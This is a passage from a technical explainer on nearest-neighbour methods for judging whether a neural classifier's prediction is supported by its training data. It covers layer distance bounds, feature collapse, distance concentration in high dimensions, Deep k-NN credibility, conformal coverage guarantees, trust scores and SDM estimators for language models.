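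$$2E[\eta(X)(1-\eta(X))] \;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

With enough data, the nearest neighbour lies so close to x that its label is practically a second draw from the class probabilities at x, and two such draws differ with probability 2η(1 − η). If every input has a 10% chance of belonging to the less likely class, the best possible error rate is 10%, while the nearest-neighbour rule has an error rate of 18%.

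Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a probability density, and that both this density and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives two short proofs that need neither condition, one of them based on work by Stone (1977). *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) points out that Cover and Hart's proof also covers more general spaces than lists of numbers, under a continuity condition. All versions assume that the training examples and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution.

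That last assumption rules out the unfamiliar inputs that support sets are supposed to detect. The theorem also doesn't help choose p, because the nearest neighbour gets arbitrarily close under every lp norm. If the distances are between activations, R* is the lowest error achievable from those activations, which is higher than from the raw input if the layer has discarded useful information.

Still, the reasoning behind the theorem explains how the two kinds of neighbourhood respond to more data. With k fixed, the k labels approach independent draws at x, so the formula (1 − q)^k becomes exact. Where classes overlap, a k-NN classifier therefore continues to mark some predictions IK however large the training set becomes. With a ball of fixed radius, any class that has a positive probability inside the ball eventually appears, so predictions remain IK only where the entire ball belongs to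 one class. This makes the ball more trustworthy where classes overlap, but also sensitive to label noise. If 1% of labels are wrong at random everywhere, a large enough training set eliminates IK altogether.

Duplicates cause a separate problem, which Devroye illustrates with the extreme case of identical inputs. Suppose all patients have the same readings and a third of them die. The nearest-neighbour rule has to break a tie among all the records, and if it always picks the oldest record, every prediction copies that one patient's outcome. The error rate then stays at either one third or two thirds, and more data never brings it to the expected value in between.

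### How far a layer can stretch a distance

Subtracting one activation from another cancels the layer's offset. The ReLU never increases a difference between two numbers, since |max(0, s) − max(0, t)| ≤ |s − t|. Only the weight matrix W can stretch l2 distances, and the most it can stretch any vector is its largest singular value σ. Hence

$$\lVert h_{i+1}(x) - h_{i+1}(z) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sigma_i \, \lVert h_i(x) - h_i(z) \rVert_2 .$$

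This is the GE group's bound for converting radii between layers. The factors multiply over several layers. If three layers have largest singular values of 3, 2 and 2, two inputs 0.1 apart end up at most 0.1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1.2 apart. The same argument works for other norms with a different factor. For l-infinity, the factor is the largest sum of absolute weights going into one neuron, and for l1, it is the largest sum of absolute weights going out of one neuron.

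The bound implies that if no training activation in the third layer lies within 1.2 of the new one, then no training input lies within 0.1 of the new input. It also limits the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose the support set uses only this layer and a radius of 1.15, the nearest example of the predicted class is at a distance of 1.02, and the nearest example of any other class is at 1.28. Both distances differ from the radius by 0.13. A change to the input of length 0.01 moves the activation by at most 0.12, so the verdict stays IK as long as the prediction stays the same.

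A network with several layers can reach the bound only if consecutive layers stretch the same direction most.

An apparent improvement in the supplement to the GE paper, taking the largest singular value of the product of the weight matrices, can fail when there are ReLUs between the layers. Suppose the first layer turns a number x into the pair (x, −x) and the second adds the two. The product of the weight matrices is zero, so the formula implies that all inputs give the same output. But the ReLU replaces the negative member of each pair with zero, so the network outputs |x|, and inputs 0 and 1 give outputs that are 1 apart. Multiplying the largest singular values of the separate matrices remains valid.

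### Why distant inputs can land together

An upper bound on how much a network stretches distances keeps nearby inputs close together, but it does not prevent distant inputs from being mapped to nearby points. The GE network for handwritten digits passes 784 pixel values to a first layer of 32 neurons, so the pixels can change in at least 752 independent directions without affecting that layer. Later layers receive only its output, so the prediction and every hidden-layer support set also stay the same. Only a support set on the raw pixels could change, and the GE experiments did not use one.

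In the harmful version of this, which researchers call feature collapse, unfamiliar inputs land among the activations of familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives it as a reason why distances in a hidden layer may fail to capture epistemic uncertainty. No choice of k, epsilon or p in that layer can undo the overlap, because the layer has already lost the information needed to separate the inputs. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) demonstrates feature collapse on two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. An ordinary network assigned strongly correlated features to both classes, yet matched the test accuracy of the network it was compared with, so accuracy alone could not have revealed the problem.

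The usual remedy is to train the network so that it satisfies a bound on both sides:

$$L_1 \lVert x - z \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(z) \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - z \rVert, \qquad L_1 > 0.$$

Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. As *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, the upper bound stops the activations from changing too much when the pixels change in meaningless ways, and the lower bound stops the network from mapping distinct inputs to the same activations. Two groups built networks on this principle in 2020. Van Amersfoort and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages the output from being too sensitive or too insensitive to the input. Liu and colleagues combined limits on the weights with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

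The triangle inequality justifies the residual design. Suppose a block computes x + r(x), and the limit on the weights ensures that r multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1. The whole block then multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks may shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it about 58-fold.

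The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible inputs if the layer has fewer numbers than the input, because a continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one must map some different points to the same point. The bound can hold at best on the part of the input space that realistic data occupy, and an unfamiliar input may lie outside that part.

Later experiments support residual connections more than the alternatives. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compares two remedies for collapse on several image collections. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, since some features that did not help to distinguish the classes still vanished completely. Two-sided bounds reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The autoencoder version of the epistemic classifier may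 therefore be vulnerable to collapse, although it also checks each reconstruction directly.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) presents a network design that guarantees the two bounds.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects to the whole approach and proposes a method without such constraints. It argues that a small upper constant promotes collapse, because the outputs of such a function crowd around their mean. This crowding does occur, but it is partly a matter of scale. Dividing every activation by 100 makes the constant 100 times smaller but leaves every nearest neighbour the same, and dividing the radius by 100 as well leaves the verdicts the same. The important property for a support set is how unevenly the layer shrinks different distances, which depends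 on the gap between L1 and L2.

More fundamentally, support sets need a layer that collapses some distances. If a layer preserved all distances exactly, each input would have the same neighbours as in the raw input space, where distance often reflects meaning poorly. A useful layer brings together photographs of the same traffic sign in sun and shade while keeping an unknown sign away from both. The two-sided bound applies equally to both kinds of difference when they are the same size.

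### A distance measure meant to undo the stretching

Virani and colleagues also propose a weighted distance that would allow the same radius in every layer. It is supposed to cancel the stretching by W, so that inputs within a distance of ε₀ always have activations within a weighted distance of ε₀. In their notation an input is a row of numbers multiplied by W from the right, and the weighted distance between two activations that differ by u is

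$$\sqrt{u^{T} D u}, \qquad D = U^{T} W \Lambda^{-1} W^{T} U,$$

where Λ contains the non-zero eigenvalues of WWᵀ and U the corresponding eigenvectors.

The formula fails even for a layer with one input, one neuron and a weight of 2. Here WWᵀ is 4, so Λ is 4, U is 1, and D is 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1. Two positive inputs 0.1 apart have activations 0.2 apart. Because D is 1, it doesn't correct this distance, so the weighted distance is also 0.2, twice the limit the formula is supposed to guarantee.

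Replacing D with (WᵀW)⁻¹ repairs the linear part, provided that W has independent columns. In the example it equals ¼, which turns 0.2 back into 0.1. In general, if two inputs differ by δ, their outputs before the ReLU differ by Wᵀδ, and the squared weighted distance is

$$\delta^{T} W (W^{T}W)^{-1} W^{T} \delta .$$

This is the squared length of the projection of δ onto the directions the layer responds to. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so the limit holds.

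The ReLU can still break it. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons, where one neuron computes x₁ and the other x₁ + x₂ − 5. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart. The ReLU sets the second neuron to zero for both, so the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0). For this layer,

$$(W^{T}W)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the weighted distance between the activations is √2, or about 1.41. Without the ReLU, the second neuron would also have differed by 1, and the negative entries would have brought the total down to 1. The GE proof relies on the fact that a ReLU never lengthens a distance. This is true for every lp norm, and for any weighting that treats the neurons separately, but not for a weighting that combines them.

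The weighted distance is at most the input distance multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W, which is about 2.6 here. That ratio can be very large, so this safe limit may be of little practical use. The errors do not affect a radius chosen by searching on validation data. Virani and colleagues recommend such a search partly because the eigenvalues of large weight matrices take too much computation to find.

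### Why distances become alike in many dimensions

If two random points have d coordinates that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each coordinate contributes on average 1/6 to their squared l2 distance, with a variance of 7/180. The squared distance therefore has a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of √(7d/180). The mean grows in proportion to d but the standard deviation only in proportion to √d, so the relative spread shrinks as d increases. For the distance itself, the standard deviation is roughly 0.59/√d of the mean, which is about 6% in 100 dimensions and 2% in 784.

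Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point. If, for some positive constant p,

$$\operatorname{var}\!\left( \frac{D^{\,p}}{E[D^{\,p}]} \right) \to 0$$

as the dimension grows, then for any ε > 0 the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. The condition makes every distance, divided by the typical distance, approach 1. The smallest and largest of a fixed number of such ratios then also approach 1, and so does their quotient. The coordinates don't have to be independent. In one of their examples every coordinate is correlated with all the others, and the distances still become alike.

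Beyer and colleagues then simulated a million uniform points to see how soon this happens. The farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. They also examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest image.

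The theorem assumes a fixed number of points, but collecting more data is not a practical way around this. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) shows that the contrast between near and far points persists only if the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

For an epistemic classifier on such data, the range of epsilon that gives IK for any one input would be tiny or absent. In 784 dimensions, nearly all distances lie within about 6% of the average. With a radius 10% below the average, most balls would be empty and the classifier would return IDK. With a radius 10% above it, a ball would contain nearly the whole training set and the classifier would return IMK.

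Distances in real data rarely become this similar. In another simulation by Beyer and colleagues, the points had up to 100 coordinates but lay on a two-dimensional plane, and the contrast stayed as high as in two dimensions. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of the 1999 theorem, that distances become alike only if the variance condition holds. They used it to show that l2 distances keep their contrast when a few hidden factors influence a large enough share of the coordinates. Photographs of one object under changing light and angle plausibly fit this condition.

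Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. Late layers come close to this, because training gathers each class together. But Beyer and colleagues add that if the query lies outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster has the same problem as choosing the nearest point. In k-NN support, an unfamiliar input may be almost equally far from all the classes, so that a tiny difference decides which one is nearest. Yet if that cluster is tight, all k neighbours come from it and agree. If the network predicts the same class, the verdict is IK, as it was for the remote point in the worked example.

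High dimensions also cause hubness, in which points near the centre of the data become neighbours of unusually many others. A few training examples can therefore appear in a large share of the support sets. Mislabelling one of these examples would turn many IK verdicts into IMK.

### Does a smaller p help?

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, asked whether some norms resist this levelling better than others. They measured relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distance divided by the nearest. For two uniform random points, with distances measured from the origin, they proved that

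$$\text{expected relative contrast} \;\approx\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{d}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{2p+1}},$$

where C does not depend on p. A smaller p gives more contrast. In simulations with ten points in 100 dimensions, l1 had a higher contrast than l2 in 98% of trials. Aggarwal and colleagues recommended l1 over l2, and values of p below 1 over both.

The formula also shows that the gain is modest. Contrast falls as 1/√d for every p, and moving from l2 to l1 raises it by 29%, so l1 in 500 dimensions gives the same contrast as l2 in 300. Even as p approaches zero, contrast is only 2.2 times that of l2.

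When p is below 1, the lp distance violates the triangle inequality, which ball trees need. With p = 0.5, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum (1, 1) has length 4. Omitting the final root solves this, because the sum of |u_j|^p obeys the triangle inequality and ranks neighbours in the same order. A program can therefore search with that sum and raise epsilon to the power p to match.

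More contrast is useful only if it leads to better neighbours. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help*, tested whether it does on 37 two-class problems with between 4 and 5,000 features. They used the 11 nearest neighbours and compared eight values of p, from 0.01 to infinity, under each combination of three ways of scaling the data and three measures of quality. l1 ranked best in six of these nine comparisons and p = 0.5 in the other three, but the differences between p = 0.5, 1 and 2 were not statistically significant in any. Pairwise tests put l2 slightly behind the other two in most cases. The extremes, p = 0.01 and l-infinity, did worst overall.

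One of the three measures counts how many of the 11 neighbours share the query's class, which is close to what a support set needs. On unscaled data, p = 0.5, 1 and 2 were each best or statistically tied for best on 31 of the 37 problems, compared with 22 for l-infinity and 17 for p = 0.01.

Mirkes and colleagues confirmed that a smaller p gives more contrast, but found that this did not improve classification and that the advantage in contrast shrinks as the dimension grows. Many of their data sets also had far fewer effective dimensions than features. For the one with 5,000 features, their two preferred estimation methods gave about 10 and 25 effective dimensions, so the distances may not have levelled out much in the first place. The evidence is indirect for support sets, because none of the problems used a network's activations, and an average count of matching neighbours is a less strict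 test than the unanimity that IK requires. It gives a weak reason to try l1 alongside l2, and a stronger one to be wary of l-infinity.

Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, explain much of the disagreement. They consider vectors with d independent coordinates that all follow the same distribution. If extreme values are rare enough and the coordinates are not too likely to fall very close to zero, then

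$$P\!\left( 1-\delta \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x \rVert_p}{(d\,\mu_p)^{1/p}} \;\le\; 1+\delta \right) \;\ge\; 1 - 2e^{-d f(\delta)},$$

where μ_p is the average of |x_j|^p and f(δ) is a positive number that does not depend on p. Lengths crowd together exponentially fast in d, and no choice of p prevents it. The result covers uniform data, the very case that had motivated the use of small p.

The exception is data whose coordinates are exactly zero with positive probability. As p approaches zero, |x_j|^p approaches 1 for every non-zero coordinate, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero coordinates. The last step in computing the length raises this sum to the power 1/p, which greatly magnifies differences in that number between vectors. ReLU layers produce many exact zeros, and the difference between two activation vectors is also exactly zero wherever the same neuron outputs zero in both.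 A very small p might therefore increase the contrast between activations, although the theorem requires independent coordinates and those of activations are not independent.

Setting p near zero would probably not produce better support sets. Tyukin and colleagues warn that when there are more data points than dimensions, many points must share the same count of differing coordinates. In a layer with 64 numbers, that count can take only 65 values. The 34,799 traffic-sign images would average 535 per value, and the order of the training data would decide which of the tied images count as the nearest. A small p also reduces the crowding of distances only if the zeros are exact. When Tyukin and colleagues replaced the zeros with 0.001, the crowding returned in their simulations except in fairly low dimensions. A p near zero also treats a neuron that is off and one that is barely on as completely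 different, while it treats outputs of 1 and 50 as no further apart than outputs of 1 and 2.

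## Scores that grade the strength of support

The three verdicts leave out much of the evidence in a neighbourhood, such as how many labels agree. Several methods therefore replace the verdicts with a number. Some count the labels that agree, some measure distances, and the most recent do both.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, step by step

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, count the neighbours whose labels differ from a given class and compare that count with the counts for ordinary inputs. For a new input x, their method finds the k most similar training examples in each of the network's l layers. It measures similarity by the angle between two activations, which gives the same ranking as l2 distance after every activation is rescaled to length 1. For each layer λ, it keeps the labels of all k neighbours, including repeats, in a list Ω_λ.

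The program then calculates a nonconformity score for every class j, and not only for the predicted one. The score is the number of neighbours, across all layers, with a label other than j:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j \,\}\big| .$$

Whether a score is high depends on what is usual for the network, so the method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. The program scores each calibration example against its true label and stores the results in a list A. The p-value of class j is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the new one:

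$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|} .$$

Three outputs follow from the p-values:

- the prediction is the class with the highest p-value
- the credibility is that highest p-value
- the confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value

Suppose a network for handwritten digits has three layers and k is 75, which gives 225 neighbours. Of these, 195 are sevens and 30 are ones. The nonconformity score is 30 for "7", 195 for "1" and 225 for every other digit. If 60 of 750 calibration examples score at least 30, the p-value of "7" is 60/750, or 0.08. If none scores at least 195, the p-value of every other digit is zero. The prediction is "7", with a credibility of 0.08 and a confidence of 1. No other digit is a serious candidate, but the support for "7" is unusually weak. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs, so they focused on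 credibility.

The prediction comes from the neighbours and can differ from the network's own. In tests, accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.1% for the neighbours and 99.2% for the network on handwritten digits, 90.9% and 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% and 93.4% on traffic signs. To grade the network's own prediction instead, a program can read off the p-value of the class that the network chose.

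The method counts disagreeing neighbours, so it tolerates labelling errors better than a support set, which a single wrong label can change. If 1% of the training labels are wrong at random, they add on average less than one disagreeing neighbour per layer, and they affect the calibration examples equally.

The total, however, doesn't show how disagreement is spread across the layers. Seventy-five disagreeing neighbours give the same score whether they fill one layer completely or make up a third of each. The count also ignores distance. In the six-point example, with l2 distance and k = 3, the three nearest neighbours of the remote point (20, 0) all belong to class B. The nonconformity of B is therefore zero, and because every calibration score is at least zero, the credibility is 1, the highest possible. An unfamiliar input gets a low credibility only if its neighbours have mixed labels,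 as they often did when Papernot and McDaniel tried images from other collections.

### Why credibility is not a probability of being right

A credibility of 0.08 means that 8% of ordinary inputs have support this weak or weaker for their true class, not that the prediction has an 8% chance of being right.

A prediction's credibility can be very far from the probability that it is correct. Suppose the method classifies 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. About 8% of ordinary inputs have at least 30 neighbours that disagree with their true class. Since the method misclassifies only 1%, at least 7% of ordinary inputs have this weak support and are still classified correctly. So at least seven in eight predictions are right among ordinary inputs with a credibility of 0.08 or less. But a network trained only on digits will be wrong about a photograph of a letter at any credibility.

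Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless judged credibility partly as if it were a probability. They grouped predictions by score, plotted each group's accuracy, and took as ideal a score that equals the group's accuracy. On ordinary test images, softmax probabilities came closer to this ideal than credibility did. This is not a failure of credibility, because credibility is a rank meant to spread ordinary inputs over the whole range, so many correct predictions must get low values.

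A rank is better suited to finding odd cases. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images with high credibility for a class other than their official label. The results included a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The comparison with calibration examples comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns p-values into a set of possible classes. With a cut-off of 0.08, the set contains every class with a p-value above 0.08. In the digit example the set is empty, because the p-value for "7" is exactly 0.08 and no other class has a higher one.

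For an ordinary input, such a set contains the true class about 92% of the time. The proof assumes only that the new input and the 750 calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 751 is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new input's score for its true class is equally likely to take any rank among the 751. The set misses the true class only if that score is among the 61 highest, which has a probability of at most 61/751, or 8.1%.

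This argument does not depend on the network, the layers or the distance measure. The guarantee would hold even if the neighbours were useless, but the sets would then contain many classes. The guarantee no longer holds for inputs of a new kind, because exchangeability fails.

Even where the coverage guarantee holds, it is an average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for the expected drop in blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough of the older patients.

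Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for their own case. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can offer this guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, it would require ranges of infinite average length at almost every point, except points that recur with positive probability.

The reason is easier to see with classes. For any input x and any class j, suppose that all inputs in a tiny region around x belonged to j and everything else stayed the same. If the region is small enough, the training data almost certainly contain nothing from it, so they would not reveal the change. A method with a 95% guarantee at every input must meet that guarantee in this case too, so its set for x must include j about 95% of the time. The same is true of every other class, so the set must list nearly all the classes nearly all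 the time, which makes it useless.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the average outcome at a given input. If the two classes are coded 0 and 1, this average is the probability of class 1. The results therefore also imply that, without assumptions, no useful estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right can come with guaranteed error limits.

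The imaginary world is strange because close neighbours of x provide no information about x. Support sets depend on the opposite assumption, that class probabilities change little over short distances. A guarantee for a single input requires such an assumption, which the examples near x can make plausible but cannot prove.

Guarantees for groups lie between the two extremes. Barber and colleagues considered requiring 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the remaining 0.5% of the population all fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the groups can be arbitrary. Restricting the groups helps, and they constructed a method for such cases, for example when each group consists of the patients within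 some distance of a given patient.

When there are only a few groups, fixed in advance, it is enough to calibrate each one separately. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) does this for a multilingual text classifier. A single threshold covered too few of the texts in difficult languages, while thresholds set from each language's own calibration examples guarantee 90% coverage within every language. However, the classifier has to decline to classify a larger share of texts in some languages than in others. The three verdicts could also serve as groups, because they depend only on the input once the training data are fixed. The guarantee for an IK verdict would then hold on average over IK inputs.

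### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, grade predictions by distance alone. Their method begins with a density filter. Within each class, it measures the distance from every training example to its tenth-nearest neighbour and discards a fixed fraction of the examples with the largest distances, since isolated examples may be outliers. The trust score of a prediction is then

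$$\xi(x) = \frac{b}{a} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class}} .$$

Without the filter, the radius of an epsilon-ball must lie between the distances a and b to give IK in one layer. A trust score above 1 therefore means that some radius gives IK, and the score is the ratio between the ends of that range. At a score of 1 or less, no radius gives IK.

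The ratio removes the need to choose a radius, but it also removes the information about how far away the examples are. At a boundary between classes, a equals b and the score is 1. Far from all the data, the score approaches 1 as well. If D is the largest distance between any two training examples, the triangle inequality implies that a and b differ by at most D, so

$$\left| \frac{b}{a} - 1 \right| \le \frac{D}{a},$$

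which shrinks to zero as the input moves away. The six-point example shows both cases, with l2 distance, no filter and B as the prediction:

| Input | a | b | Trust score | Verdict with a ball of radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), on the boundary | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | IMK |
| (2, 0.8), slightly nearer to B | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.26 | IK |
| (20, 0), remote | 16 | 19 | 1.19 | IDK |
| (1000, 0), very remote | 996 | 999 | 1.003 | IDK |

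A cut-off of 1.2 would reject all of these except (2, 0.8), but a person given the rejected cases could not tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Remote inputs can also pass, because their score gets close to 1 only when they are far away compared with the gap between the classes. If two tight clusters lie 100 apart, an input 50 beyond one of them scores 150/50 = 3, although it resembles nothing in the training data. Reporting the value of *a* next to the ratio would solve both problems.

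Jiang and colleagues also proved a theorem about the score. It compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable class and whose error rate is the Bayes error R*. The main assumption concerns the dense region of each class, M_i. For some margin γ, it requires that

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1-\gamma \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{class } i \text{ is more probable than class } j \text{ at } x .$$

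The theorem further assumes independent training examples that lie mostly on a smooth surface of lower dimension, with well-behaved edges to the dense regions and less scattered noise than the filter removes. With enough data, and ignoring a correction for estimation error, the following then holds with high probability for all inputs at once:

$$\xi < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one}, \qquad \xi > \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{they agree}.$$

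With γ = 0.2, a score below 0.8 indicates disagreement and a score above 1.25 indicates agreement. The theorem is inconclusive for scores between these values.

The result follows largely from its main assumption, which already states that the clearly nearer class is the more probable one. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a prediction can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. If 45% of patients with certain readings die, the best possible prediction is survival, which is wrong 45% of the time. The result also requires a lot of data, because the bound on the estimation error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(2d)}$ for n examples on a d-dimensional surface. Halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many examples when d = 2, and at least about a million times as many when d = 10.

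The trust score worked well on data with few features. Jiang and colleagues used it to rank the predictions of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five standard datasets, and it separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own probabilities did. Its advantage shrank as a network became more accurate. On images of handwritten digits and house numbers, and on CIFAR-10, it brought little or no improvement, whichever late layer the distances came from, and the result on a hundred-class dataset was essentially negative. Late layers may contain little information about reliability that the softmax doesn't already use.

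Later researchers tried to add information missing from the ratio. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) measures an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours from every class and learns to combine these values with the classifier's output probabilities.

*TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) uses no stored examples. It alters the input slightly until the network is almost certain of its prediction, then measures the angle between the activations before and after. It treats a small angle as a sign of reliability. But the network's own certainty defines the target, and Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can be almost certain very far from its training data. Such an input needs hardly any alteration, so it could receive an excellent score even though no training data supports the prediction.

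### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) proposed a single formula for language models that combines labels, distances and the network's own scores. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) gave a simpler version later that year. A small extra network compresses the final-layer activations of a language model with fixed weights to 1,000 numbers. It computes new class scores z from these numbers, so the small network's prediction can differ from the language model's.

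To compute Similarity, q, the program sorts the training examples by their l2 distance from the input in this compressed form. Starting with the nearest, it counts the examples that come before the first one whose label differs from the prediction or that the extra network misclassifies. Without the condition about correct classification, q would be the largest k for which a k-NN neighbourhood gives IK.

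Distance, d, is the share of held-out examples that were farther from their nearest training example than the new input is from its own. The program works this out for each class separately and keeps the lowest value. An input that is farther away than every held-out example gets d = 0. The class scores supply the magnitude, and the probability of class i is

$$\mathrm{SDM}_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\, z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d\, z_c}} .$$

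This is the ordinary softmax after multiplying all the scores by d · ln(2 + q). Temperature scaling uses one constant for all inputs, whereas here each input gets its own factor from its neighbours. For class scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the ordinary softmax gives a top probability of 0.67, the results are as follows:

| Matching neighbours, q | Distance value, d | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
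| 100 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| any number | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row remedies the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues described, because d = 0 makes all the classes equally probable however large the scores become. This works only if an unfamiliar input is also far away in the compressed form, so it would fail under feature collapse.

Very large scores can still produce a high probability despite weak support when d is above zero. Suppose the scores are 40, 20 and 0, the nearest neighbour has the wrong label, and 80% of held-out examples were closer to the training data than this input. Then q is 0, d is 0.2, and the top probability is still 94%. Schmaltz (2025) acknowledges this weakness in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, so the method doesn't accept a prediction based on the formula alone.

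Instead, a program uses calibration examples to look for a "high-reliability region". It first reduces q for inputs with a low top probability. It then raises the minimum value of this adjusted q until, in every class, about 95% of the remaining calibration examples have a probability of at least 0.95 for their true class. The method accepts a new prediction only if its adjusted q reaches this minimum and its probability reaches the threshold for its class. If no minimum works, the method rejects everything. The ordinary rank argument of conformal prediction doesn't exactly apply here, because the same examples determine both the region and the thresholds inside it. Schmaltz says the region meets the conformal assumptions only approximately.

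### How the combined score performed

Schmaltz tested the method on two language models with a target accuracy of 95%. The extra networks learned from film reviews or from short true and false statements. The tests used further reviews, social media posts instead of reviews, and 245 statements that a language model had written. For the smaller model, Phi-3.5, the table compares the method with a softmax threshold on an extra network of the same design:

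| Test data | Softmax threshold: accepted | Accuracy | High-reliability region: accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84% | 99% | about 68% | 99% |
| Social media posts | 9–10% | 85% | under 2% | 100% |
| True or false statements | 41% | 87% | 12% | 100% |

On familiar reviews, the method accepted fewer predictions for the same accuracy. It did better than the softmax threshold, which fell well short of 95%, when the data changed, but mostly by rejecting nearly everything. The 12% of statements it accepted amount to about 29 predictions, all of them "true". Even with all 29 correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 10%, so this result alone cannot establish that the method met its target.

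With the larger model, Mixtral, no region of the calibration data for the statements met the 95% target, so the method rejected all of them. After Schmaltz lowered the target to 94%, the method accepted 19%, with 96% accuracy. Only 80% of the few statements it accepted as false were false. A Bayesian alternative did fairly well on the social media posts, accepting about 12% of Mixtral's predictions with 96% accuracy, compared with about 2% and 95% for Schmaltz's method. However, only 79% of its "negative" verdicts were right, compared with about 95% for Schmaltz's.

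The first paper called the estimates "remarkably robust" to changes in the data. The later one adds that no method can stay calibrated under every possible change. For example, if the correct label for a kind of input changes, the stored neighbours still have the old label. The method must also store the compressed training examples and search them for every prediction. Schmaltz ran these tests and founded Reexpress AI, which develops the method, so independent replications would be especially valuable.

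Schmaltz has since moved from classifying texts to checking a language model's answers. In a 2026 version of the fine-tuning study, models have to put the last three words of a sentence in the right order, and an SDM estimator judges whether the answer is correct, with a target accuracy of 99%. Schmaltz trained four models on correct answers only. They solved about nine in ten of the Wikipedia sentences, but only 2 of the 24 estimators built on them found any region that met the target. Four other models, which also learned to recognise wrong answers, solved the task about equally well. Their estimators accepted 4% to 9% of the judgements, with an accuracy of 99% or more. On sentences of 60 words, longer than most of the training sentences, they accepted less than 0.3%.

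A Gemma model without any extra training had the highest acceptance rate, 63%, but solved only 0.2% of the Wikipedia sentences. Nearly all of its answers were wrong, and the estimator could confidently classify them as wrong. Coverage here measures how many answers the estimator can classify as either right or wrong, so a user who wants correct answers needs to count only those classified as correct.

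## Benchmark tests on clean, noisy and unfamiliar inputs

Coverage means little without the accuracy of the accepted predictions, and the accuracy of the rejected ones shows how much the caution costs. Virani and colleagues reported all three figures when they tested epistemic classifiers on six small data sets:

| Data set | Task | Numbers per input | Classes | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
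| Grid Stability | whether a power grid is stable | 13 | 2 | 93.7% |
| Iris | species of a flower | 4 | 3 | 100% |
| Italy Power Demand | season, from one day's electricity use | 24 | 2 | 95.4% |
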